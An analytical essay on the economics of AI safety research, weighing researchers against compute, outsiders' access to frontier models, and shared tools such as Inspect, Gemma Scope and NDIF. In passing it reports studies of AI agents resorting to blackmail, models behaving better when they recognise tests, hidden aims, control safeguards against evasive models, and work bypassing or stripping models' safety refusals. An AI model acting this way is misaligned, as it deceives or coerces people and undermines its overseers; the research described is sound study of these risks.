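In the same Google DeepMind hiring post, Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team, wrote that compute was not the bottleneck for any of its current projects and that the team was "much much more people-constrained than compute-constrained". In a footnote, he added that for increases of up to 25 percent, he expected a given percentage increase in people to have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in compute.

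That is an estimate of e_L / e_C, and it puts the threshold at 0.1. By Shah's figure, the team would be short of compute only if its compute cost less than a tenth of its payroll. Google DeepMind doesn't publish either amount. But Shah describes the team as having substantial compute and prefers projects that use a lab's advantages, including very compute-intensive projects, so its compute probably cost more than that. If so, the team was short of people in the strict sense.

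There are reasons to discount this somewhat. The number is one manager's judgement, and it comes from a job advertisement in which Shah was answering applicants' worry that the team lacked chips. He also thinks the advantage of hiring holds only for modest growth, because adding another person to a team that is growing too fast can make it less productive.

By December 2025 Shah was describing the shortage differently. He told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his team mostly knew what it needed to do and that the hard part was getting it into Gemini, Google's main family of models. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. The team therefore wanted more software engineers who would do the obvious thing and see it through. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*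 (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) confirmed the shift towards putting safety measures into production. Neither more compute nor researchers who mainly want to write papers would help much with that kind of work.

Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that labs already employ many safety researchers, and that some of them would do more good in government or a nonprofit. This is compatible with Shah's view, because Irving was comparing one more person at a lab with one more person elsewhere, while Shah was comparing another person with more compute inside one lab. A lab can have more safety researchers than is ideal for the world and still be more short of researchers than of compute.

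*What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* (Bhatia, 2026) reports a survey that asked 121 people who work hands-on with AI systems about their biggest bottleneck in advancing safety and alignment work. Thirty percent chose the limits of human feedback, 24 percent evaluation, 22 percent gaps in theory, and 15 percent compute and resources. The last category includes more than compute, so the share for compute alone may be lower. However, Prolific, which published the survey, sells access to people who provide human feedback. About half the respondents were AI engineers or researchers, and Bhatia doesn't say how many did safety work as their main job.

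### How much compute different kinds of safety work need

Theoretical work needs the least compute. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to study superhuman AI systems with mathematical models and scaled-down experiments, which don't require frontier-scale training. Conceptual work can still matter a great deal to the labs. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, especially its distinction between models that a lab can trust to monitor others and models that it can't. Theory may need more compute in the future. Irving expects much of it to be unusually easy to automate, with models using inference compute to propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs.

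Evaluations use inference compute too, and the amount grows with the number of models, the number of questions and the length of the tasks. The harder part is usually deciding what to test and what counts as a bad answer, and a team gains little from running a poor test ten times as often. In Bhatia's survey, 47 percent of respondents named designing evaluation methods among the human contributions they relied on most.

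Interpretability projects vary so much in the compute they need that a budget line labelled "interpretability" gives almost no indication of how many chips the work requires. Some projects study tiny models that fit on a single GPU, and Google DeepMind's team says it would do such work faster on infrastructure outside Google. At the other extreme, Anthropic researchers cataloguing the concepts inside one of the company's 2024 models estimated that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model did.

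Training experiments can require little compute. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method for making reasoning models (which write out their thinking before they answer) safer by training them on material they generate themselves. All its experiments ran on two H100s, half as many chips as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use, though an H100 is better than many university GPUs. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses its reporting checklist to ask authors to estimate their total compute and to say whether failed and preliminary runs used more than the published experiments. For budgeting, that total matters more than the number of chips, because the published experiments may have followed months of runs that didn't work.

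Anthropic's fellowship for new safety researchers gives a better idea of a whole project's budget. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offers each fellow $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus roughly $15,000 a month for compute. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the compute money would rent about seven H100s around the clock. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. More than 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced a paper.

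One of the fellows' projects, which Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, illustrates how safety researchers use chip-hours. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The fellows found that harmful traits can also transfer this way, that rigorous filtering of the data did not prevent the transfer, and that it occurred only when both models started from the same base model. Researchers have to train new students under different conditions to establish limits like these, but they don't need frontier models.

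A fellow's ratio of compute to pay is 0.9, which is above even the 0.82 threshold from Greenblatt's exponents, so on those figures fellows aren't short of compute. But the stipend doesn't include the time of the Anthropic researchers who mentor them. If mentoring and office space cost another $10,000 a month, the ratio would fall to 0.56, and the answer would depend on whether Greenblatt's exponents or Shah's estimate is more accurate for this kind of work.

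Oversight experiments, which test ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, need both compute and researchers. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. Training with debate takes several long arguments and a verdict, where ordinary training might need one answer and a score. Google DeepMind's team hoped to show during 2025 that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task. To make this practical, the team allowed an artificially weak source of feedback to stand in for the human supervisor. This saves expert time, but someone still has to test whether the result holds with real people.

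### Whether safety research is short of talent

Surveys of the field regularly find a shortage of people, but they rarely ask about compute. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), for example, reports the hiring needs of 38 leaders of safety organisations. Job-seekers can use the results to see which skills are scarce, but because the survey is about hiring, funders can't use them to decide whether to pay for a researcher or a cluster of chips.

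"Talent" is too broad a word for what AI safety lacks, because the field can have many applicants and still be short of experienced researchers who can supervise others. MATS Research, which trains people to enter the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and identified this shortage as the bottleneck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of such evidence, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026, many of them quite junior.

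This complicates the dollar test, which assumes that a dollar of salary buys more of the scarce input. If no senior researcher is available at the going rate, the dollar pays for a junior one whom nobody has time to supervise. Spending it on compute could then raise output more, even though talent is the bottleneck. If the money could free some of a senior researcher's time, that might be better than either. About ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team did substantial mentoring outside the company in the year before the 2025 post, supervising around 50 researchers who produced about 25 papers.

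The same arrangement makes outside research look less dependent on compute. Shah tends to steer projects that don't need a lab's compute, models or inside knowledge towards outside collaborators, and keeps the compute-intensive ones for his own team. Researchers outside labs rarely report that a lack of compute is delaying their current projects, because the projects that would need more are done inside labs. The case for a real compute shortage is strongest for university and nonprofit groups that have experienced engineers and want to run large training or oversight experiments but can't pay for them. The surveys since 2025 contain very little information about those groups.

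For theory, evaluation design and putting safety measures into products, the evidence suggests that people are scarcer than compute. The strongest evidence is Shah's account of his team. Some researchers wish the field were short of compute instead. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field needs ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and instruction-following. Without such methods, extra compute is of little use. A team that found one could quickly become short of compute.

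AI tools could have the same effect by adding labour. Shah told Wiblin that AI systems able to speed up capability research should speed up safety research too, provided the lab is willing to devote compute to it. His ten-to-one estimate dates from early 2025, and if σ is below 1, it would no longer hold once each researcher could do much more. With σ at 0.5 and experimental compute fixed, tripling the team's effective labour cuts the ratio from 10 to about 3.3. A tenfold increase cuts it to 1, and the team would then be short of compute whenever it spent less on experiments than on pay.

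## Access to frontier models as a third input

The dollar test compares two inputs that a team can buy, but access to a model is often not for sale. According to *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), the public could not buy access to the strongest models inside the labs in late June 2026, and almost no outside safety group had access either. A nonprofit with fifty researchers and a thousand H100s could have run any model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) were public, but it could not have queried the model it was most worried about. Anthropic let some outside organisations use its strongest model for cyber defence, but Nardo points out that it chose organisations with critical infrastructure to protect, so a safety group could not have qualified just by improving its security.

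Access also differs from chips in that one team's use mostly doesn't reduce what is left for others, though each outside team needs some chip time and lab staff. Labs limit access mainly because of the risks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list theft of the model, leaks of trade secrets and exploitation by state-sponsored attackers. Even modest access can reveal parts of a model's design, which an outsider can work out from the probability the model gives to each possible next word (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

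### What each kind of access makes possible

| Access | What it lets a researcher do | A question it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | Does the model agree with false claims when a user insists on them? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | How little extra training undoes its refusals to help with dangerous requests? |
| Reading activations | Record the numbers inside the model as it runs | Does an internal signal separate lies from honest mistakes? |
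| Full weights | Change or remove any part of the model | Does it behave worse after losing the part that recognises tests? |
| Training data | Search what the model learned from | Did it copy a bad habit or develop it without examples? |
| Intermediate versions | Compare snapshots saved during training | At what point did it begin to hide its aims? |

The rows are only partly cumulative. Someone with full weights can do everything in the rows above, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data and documentation as a separate kind of access, and a lab can let outsiders query an intermediate version of a model without showing them the model's internals.

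Research that looks successful can be wrong because the researchers lacked information about the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had not had that training. They also reviewed 66 safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied solely on models reached through a developer's interface. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 used only models built in-house, compared with one of the 18 from universities.

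Short access periods also limit outside evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most of them, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were a rare exception.

### The argument that safety research needs frontier models

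Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the claim that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with the thing they study. The company concedes that this alone does not require frontier models, since smaller ones might do. It therefore adds that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes because of sudden changes, and gives four more specific premises:

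1. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and are hard to work on without such systems.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles.
3. Safety researchers care about future models, so they need to know how methods and problems change as models grow.
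4. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic concludes that safety research needs an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first.

The second premise has weakened the most. In 2023, few groups outside the big companies could run a model good enough for debate, but now anyone with the hardware can download one. Debate still needs a capable model, but it no longer has to be a frontier model. The third premise requires models of many sizes, of which only the largest has to be a frontier model. The first premise is stronger, because each new generation of models may behave in ways that nobody could have studied before.

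Even if all four premises hold, they show only that safety researchers need access to frontier models. The conclusion that a safety-minded group has to build them also requires assuming that existing builders won't share access. This assumption matters because building has risks, and Anthropic admits that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *The Checklist*, a post by an Anthropic researcher, ties safety more closely to the company's technical success, saying that its safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology and that a failed training run would be concerning for that reason.

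### The argument for theory and smaller models

Critics of the labs argue instead that researchers can do much of the important safety work with mathematics or with models far behind the best. They add that capability research contributes little to safety and creates new risks, such as models that deceive their developers. On this view, safety research could continue during a pause in frontier development, and the pause would give it time to catch up.

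The argument also depends on the unstated premise that lessons from small models carry over to large ones. They often do when the lesson is about how training works, as in the Anthropic fellows' experiment with owls. But a small model can't be used to study an ability it lacks. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager about "variable binding", keeping track of what x and y stand for in a conversation. In 2023, GPT-4 did this easily but open models struggled, and the researcher doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism in a model that barely had the ability.

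### What the publication record shows

A 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong tested both positions on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model read each work, compared the models used in the work with the best available at the time, and scored how much the central result depended on frontier capability. It could score 477 of the 521.

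| Works | Theory or non-frontier models were enough | Stronger models helped | Frontier access was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored works | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most-cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| With a frontier lab among the authors' employers | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Without one | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The middle column includes an experiment in which AI agents resorted to blackmail. The experimenters tested frontier models, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, also blackmailed in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario. The last column includes OpenAI's work on training a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI used its o1 model for this work before releasing it.

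The need for frontier models varies greatly by field. All 43 theory papers and 86.5 percent of interpretability papers needed no frontier model. Stronger models helped with 62.5 percent of evaluation papers. AI control had the highest share of papers for which frontier access was necessary, at 8.9 percent. Control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, and they can't test such safeguards properly with a weak model.

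The scores are rough. When the analyst scored ten works by hand, the language model's scores matched on five and were one step away on the others. None of the ten fell in the frontier-dependent category, so this check did not test that category. Still, the rubric was deliberately tilted towards frontier dependence, and only 5 percent of a sample of 100 works were scored as frontier-dependent, so the category is probably small under any reasonable wording of the rubric.

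A bigger problem is that the review misses projects abandoned for lack of access, since they never become papers. Seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed cited access as a deciding factor in which projects went ahead. The review also misses research that labs do but don't publish. The 2.7 percent figure therefore probably understates how much worthwhile research needs frontier access.

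The results also do not support the claim that capability progress contributes little to safety. Many of the "non-frontier" models in these papers had been at or near the frontier a year or two earlier. The share of work that needed only theory or non-frontier models fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, after good chat models arrived, and then stayed roughly level. Safety researchers can evidently do most of their published work without current frontier models, but the fall in 2023 suggests that they would have lost something if the frontier had stopped advancing.

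### How far behind outsiders are

Outsiders' distance from the frontier depends mainly on open-weight models, which other organisations can host and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

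Three months is at the low end of estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

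All these figures compare open models with closed models that labs have released. Nardo guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Adding Raschka's three months would put an outsider working with open weights six to nine months behind a lab's own staff. Outsiders can't easily check Nardo's guess because the capabilities of unreleased models are especially hard to assess (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

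A lag of six or even nine months between closed and open models hardly matters to someone studying why a training method goes wrong. It matters more to someone studying a new ability, such as recognising a test and behaving better during it. Outsiders can study the ability once an open model acquires it, but by then customers may have been using closed models with the same ability for months.

The lag between open-weight and frontier models is the wrong measure for questions about one particular model. Kimi and Claude were trained differently and on different data, so even if they scored the same on benchmarks, a researcher could not learn from Kimi's internals whether Claude has a hidden aim. Only Anthropic can provide access to Claude's internals.

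Open-weight releases also omit most of what the last two rows of the access table list. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists some model families that do include data and code, such as Pythia and OLMo, but these are well behind the frontier. A researcher who wants to trace a behaviour to its source in the data therefore often has to use a much weaker model.

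### What access does to the value of people and compute

Greenblatt's formula can be extended to show the effect of access:

output = A × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the available model can answer the team's question. The team of ten researchers with one unit of compute has an output of 100 with full access. If an open model is 60 percent as good for their question, A is 0.6 and output falls to 60. A second unit of compute then adds 22 instead of 37, and ten more researchers add 28 instead of 46. Full access would add 40, more than either. With these exponents, full access is worth more than doubling the compute whenever A is below about 0.73. The value of 0.6 is invented, and nobody has measured A, but the multiplication shows why limited access lowers the return on a team's other inputs.

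Access to weights is, in turn, of little use without chips. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. An Anthropic fellow's compute budget would rent that many for about six days a month. Fine-tuning usually takes even more memory, though hosted research services can spread the cost across many users.

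Researchers use models as assistants as well as objects of study, and a commenter on Nardo's post pointed out that the two uses need different access. An assistant mainly has to be strong, affordable and willing to help, and even a released model may refuse. In the same discussion, one researcher called the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's models a huge issue for control work, although another had run interpretability experiments on small models with no refusals.

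If AI keeps speeding up research, a constant lag in access to the best models puts outside groups further behind. In one forecast that Nardo uses, AI makes software research at the leading lab 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, and about twice as fast for an outsider whose models are three months older. By February 2029, the lab's research is 84 times as fast and the outsider's is 9 times as fast. Nardo therefore suggests that equal access might help outside groups more than ten times the staff. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the staff with the same compute multiplies output by about 3.5, and by less in practice because large teams are harder to coordinate. This is much more than the 1.4-fold gap forecast for 2028 but much less than the ninefold gap forecast for 2029, so Nardo's claim depends on a very steep acceleration. Nardo also expects the forecast to overstate the gap, because much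 outside work is harder for AI to speed up than software research.

Labs may also stop releasing their best research models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected labs to release them publicly.

A funder who gives chips to an outside group should therefore ask which questions the group wants to answer. If it wants to inspect the internals of an unreleased model, A is zero and a thousand chips add nothing. The group will probably turn to projects that open models allow, and the chips are then worth whatever the best of those projects yields. That could be a lot for interpretability and training experiments. If the group wants to test a lab's newest model or the safeguards around it, the funder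 would do better to help negotiate access. Chips might help with that too, because labs are short of them and could trade access for time on an outside group's data centre, if the government allowed it.

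## Shared infrastructure and increasing returns to scale

A funder who wants to help outside groups could spend some of the money on something they all use, such as testing software, a cluster or a large model that someone else runs. Whether this is better than separate grants depends partly on returns to scale, which describe how output changes when every input grows by the same factor. Returns are constant if doubling every input doubles output, increasing if output more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. A team can have constant returns to scale and still get less from each extra chip when its other inputs stay fixed. Greenblatt's formula assumes constant returns, because its exponents sum to one, so it can't show whether one large research effort is more efficient than several small ones.

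Increasing returns can come from fixed costs. A cluster needs an administrator whether ten people use it or fifty, so the cost per project falls as projects are added. Increasing returns can also come from non-rival tools, such as a program for testing models, which works as well for the hundredth team as for the first. Some experiments also have a minimum size. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which takes up a terabyte of GPU memory, or at least 13 H100s. A group with four H100s can't run experiments on such a model on its own, but four such groups could pool their chips and take turns.

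### The replication argument

The usual argument for increasing returns starts from copying. The economist Paul Romer used a version of it to explain economic growth. For safety research, with invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. Ten safety teams cost $1 million a year each in pay and chips, and each produces one useful result a year. All of them use a testing program that costs $2 million a year to maintain. Ten results therefore cost $12 million.
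2. A funder adds ten more teams, as good as the first ten and with the same chips, to work on different questions of equal value. Output doubles to 20 results.
3. The new teams use the existing program, so the total cost rises to $22 million instead of $24 million. The cost of a result falls from $1.2 million to $1.1 million.
4. If the funder does double the budget to $24 million, the remaining $2 million can go into improving the program. Output then more than doubles, as long as a better program makes the teams at least slightly more productive.

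In symbols, with T for the quality of the tool, steps 2 and 4 are

F(2L, 2C, T) = 2F(L, C, T), so F(2L, 2C, 2T) > 2F(L, C, T).

The saving in step 3 is limited because each result still needs its own team, which costs $1 million. Sharing the program more widely can therefore cut the cost per result by at most a sixth. Larger gains require the tool to improve as the field grows. Step 2 is the weakest step because it assumes an unlimited supply of equally good researchers and questions.

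### When a platform pays for itself

Suppose a platform takes 10 engineer-years to maintain each year, and each year saves every user 0.3 years of work on their own tools. It breaks even at 34 users (10/0.3 ≈ 33.3). With 340 users, it saves 102 years of work for the same 10 engineer-years of maintenance.

Supporting users raises the threshold. If each user needs 0.1 engineer-years of help and bug fixes, the net saving per user is 0.2 engineer-years and the platform needs 50 users. The threshold also depends on who counts as a user, because colleagues already share tools. If a team of five would have spent one engineer-year on its own platform, the saving is 0.2 engineer-years per person, and the threshold is again 50 people, or ten teams. The calculation assumes that users would have built the tool themselves. For someone who would have dropped the project instead, the benefit is the value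 of the project.

Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, has probably passed its threshold. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024. Inspect runs multi-step tests, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs, and a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own framework, citing Inspect features that would have taken it months to build. METR has built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect.

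More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. AISI doesn't say how much staff time it spends on the program, but if it spent 10 engineer-years a year, Inspect would make up for that time by saving those contributors alone about two working weeks each per year. The contributors also improve the tool for everyone else, which is the kind of gain that step 4 requires. Download figures are much less useful. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page shows 115.5 million downloads, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days, but it counts automated systems that may reinstall the program every time they run.

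Besides a testing program, an evaluation team needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track its calls to model providers, and machines to host models. According to AISI, every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch and rarely documents it. AISI has therefore published a guide to its own setup, including code where possible.

Shared software can also reduce the compute that research needs. AISI offers a free tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough, which saves inference compute. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a free program for reading and changing a model's activations. On one large open model, it processes text more than 40 times as fast as a widely used standard library. In a demonstration of a complete interpretability task, it was about seven times as fast. For a group that mainly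 does such tasks, downloading the program is like having several times as many chips, and it doesn't reduce the number available to other groups.

### Gemma Scope

Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many simpler signals. Some signals correspond to ideas a person can recognise, such as fraudulent emails. Every layer of every model needs its own autoencoders, and training a full set is expensive.

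*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models and released them for free. The work took over 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a fifth of that total takes about 44,000 chip-hours, or $130,000 at $3 an hour. Higher numerical precision could double the cost. That range is only nine months to a year and a half of one Anthropic fellow's compute budget, so compute can't have been the only obstacle for outside groups. Lieberum and colleagues call the project a significant engineering challenge, and the storage and engineering could easily have cost more than the chips.

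The team also spread fixed costs within the project. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Training a single autoencoder without delays required reading more than a gibibyte of data per second, so several training jobs shared one server that read the data for all of them. A group training only one autoencoder would have needed to read data at the same rate, with no other jobs to share it.

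Once Google DeepMind had trained the autoencoders, each additional user cost it almost nothing. But twenty users saved less than twenty times the cost of the full set, because few of them would have trained a full set themselves. Most would have trained autoencoders for only a layer or two, or studied something else.

This kind of fixed cost recurs with each new generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models, came out 16 months after the first set and involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first. The company credits the first release with enabling research on hallucination, hidden knowledge in models and training safer models. Researchers have begun to use the second, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). If a set of tools is current for only a year or two, it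 has to be used enough in that time to justify its cost.

### Sharing one running model

A published tool doesn't help a group that can't run the model it applies to. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded on a cluster so that researchers can experiment on them remotely. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to set it up.

On an ordinary shared cluster, each researcher reserves machines and loads a separate copy of the model. With NDIF, the researcher writes the experiment as short instructions for which activations to record or change. The server inserts these steps into the model's normal computation and returns the results without permanently altering the model, so several people can use the same copy. Ten groups would need at least 130 H100s to run their own copies of the 530-billion-parameter model, but could share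 one copy on 13 if they didn't mind waiting.

The case for sharing is strongest for large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared reserved machines with the shared NDIF service on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on reserved machines grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF users had practically none. Sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

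Such a service had many potential users. In a set of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that about 61 percent of those written since February 2023 still studied weak models, even though much better open ones existed. They suggest engineering barriers as one reason. Another is that small models are often good enough for the question being studied.

NDIF lists 32 papers that used its resources, which works out to about $280,000 of the grant per paper. If the number of papers doubled with no new money, the cost per paper would halve. This average isn't the cost of an extra paper, because some of the papers would have appeared anyway and the grant wasn't the only source of support. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NDIF also draws on a university supercomputer and on NAIRR, a national pool of computing for researchers. NAIRR has supported more than 600 research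 teams since 2024, but its projects range from crop pests to cancer treatment, so we can't infer much about safety research from that number.

### Pooling chips

Sharing a cluster can be cheaper even though chips, unlike software, are rival, because groups rarely need all their chips all the time. If ten groups each need 32 chips for a quarter of the time, at unrelated moments, they need 320 chips in separate clusters, but a shared pool of 160 would meet everyone's needs about 98 percent of the time. For a hundred such groups, the pool could shrink to about a third of what they would need separately, but never below a quarter. Most of the saving therefore comes from pooling the first ten groups. The saving would be smaller in practice, since researchers tend to want chips in the same weeks before a conference deadline.

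The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a free cluster for safety researchers, with 256 A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100) and a support team. CAIS doesn't give the cluster's cost. As a rough guide, the University of Utah's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs* prices 80 high-end Nvidia chips in ten servers at $2.15 million. At the same price per chip, 256 would cost about $6.9 million before electricity and staff.

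The cluster has supported dozens of papers, including one on automatically bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Some of the work didn't need a large machine, such as a project in which researchers removed most of an open model's refusals on a budget of a few hundred dollars. For projects like that, a shared cluster mainly saves people from having to find and set up chips. New outside applicants can currently get access only if they have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Inspect doesn't need such a rule, because a new user doesn't slow down the others.

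### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million in compute over five years for AI safety and security research in Britain. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that AI capabilities and AI safety must improve together. The planned work includes testing AI agents and finding ways to reduce their risks. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the recipients include Imperial College and two research programmes, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford and University College London. British cloud companies are to supply the compute, but Nvidia had not settled which ones or on what terms.

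The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the pledge as support for academic labs. It averages $50 million a year, enough to keep about 1,900 H100s running around the clock at $3 per chip-hour, or about 950 at $6. The hourly price used to value the compute therefore matters as much as the dollar total. At $3, the whole pool could do the training compute behind the first Gemma Scope in a day or two.

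The returns to scale from Nvidia's pledge depend on how the universities divide it. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) notes that the split among the labs was still open. If each researcher gets a few chips, doubling the pledge would roughly double the number of small projects. If each lab can also book most of the pool of chips for a week, it can run experiments too large for its own share.

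EconoTimes says the support is computing capacity rather than grant money, so someone else has to pay the researchers. If each researcher had an Anthropic fellow's compute budget, $50 million a year would cover about 280 people, whose stipends would cost around $56 million. Without a matching increase in staff, the extra chips would bring diminishing returns, as usually happens when only one input grows.

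### Duplication and the supply of good questions

Real teams sometimes choose the same question, whereas in the replication argument new teams always work on new ones. The table is based on the costs from the earlier example and 50 equally good questions. Each team picks one question at random without knowing the others' choices. Two teams that pick the same question produce one result between them.

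| Teams | Total cost | Cost per result with no overlap | Distinct results with overlap | Cost per distinct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7m | $1.40m | 4.8 | $1.46m |
| 10 | $12m | $1.20m | 9.1 | $1.31m |
| 20 | $22m | $1.10m | 16.6 | $1.32m |
| 40 | $42m | $1.05m | 27.7 | $1.52m |
| 80 | $82m | $1.02m | 40.1 | $2.05m |

Sharing the program among more teams lowers the cost per result, up to 13 or 14 teams. Beyond that, duplication adds more to the cost than sharing saves. With 500 good questions instead of 50, the turning point comes at about 44 teams. Assuming that teams choose questions at random overstates duplication in one way, because researchers talk to one another, and understates it in another, because fashionable topics attract more than their share of people. Some duplication is also worthwhile, because a second team that gets the same answer makes the first team's result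 more credible.

Some research questions are also more valuable than others, and if researchers take the most promising ones first, each new team starts with a less valuable question than the last. This probably matters less in AI safety than in an older field, because every generation of models brings new behaviour to study. Still, safety research needs a growing supply of good problems, as well as good tools, to keep returns from falling.

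Shared tools can make the overlap worse. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it hopes Gemma Scope 2 will be useful to others. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, is moving its teaching material to Gemma Scope 2. Newcomers may therefore learn a method just as some of the people who know it best are putting less effort into it. That could be fine, since a tool can stay useful after basic research on it has slowed. But a free, well-documented tool for one family of models makes some questions much easier to study than others, and people will tend to choose those questions.

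When a field relies on one program, an error in that program can affect everyone's results. Lin's team checked interp-engine against other programs on more than 50 models, found errors in several of the others, and helped fix them. This check was possible only because more than one program existed, so some duplicated engineering is worth keeping even when a single platform would be cheaper.

### Tools that stay inside a lab

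The replication argument also assumes that every team can use the tool, but many of the best tools are available only inside the company that built them. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for studying large models, allowed researchers to run any code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that this made it unsafe for several people to share one copy of the model, so each user needed a separate one. Outsiders couldn't use Garçon, and although they can use NDIF, it doesn't host closed models such as Claude. NDIF's developers argue that a lab could offer a similar service without revealing a model's weights.

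If three labs each have 10 full-time engineers working on similar safety tools, a shared version could free as many as 20 of them. The actual number would be smaller because the tools have to work with each lab's own software and chips. Labs also have commercial reasons not to share, since a competitor could profit from any safety method that also improves capabilities.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the collaboration to airlines and aircraft makers cooperating on safety. He said that working together mattered more than first getting an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A bill in Congress would create a limited exemption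 for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Sharing such data could spare each lab from having to discover the same threat separately. It would do little to reduce the duplicated cost of interpretability tools or evaluation software, and Kitson's description of the exemption doesn't include either.

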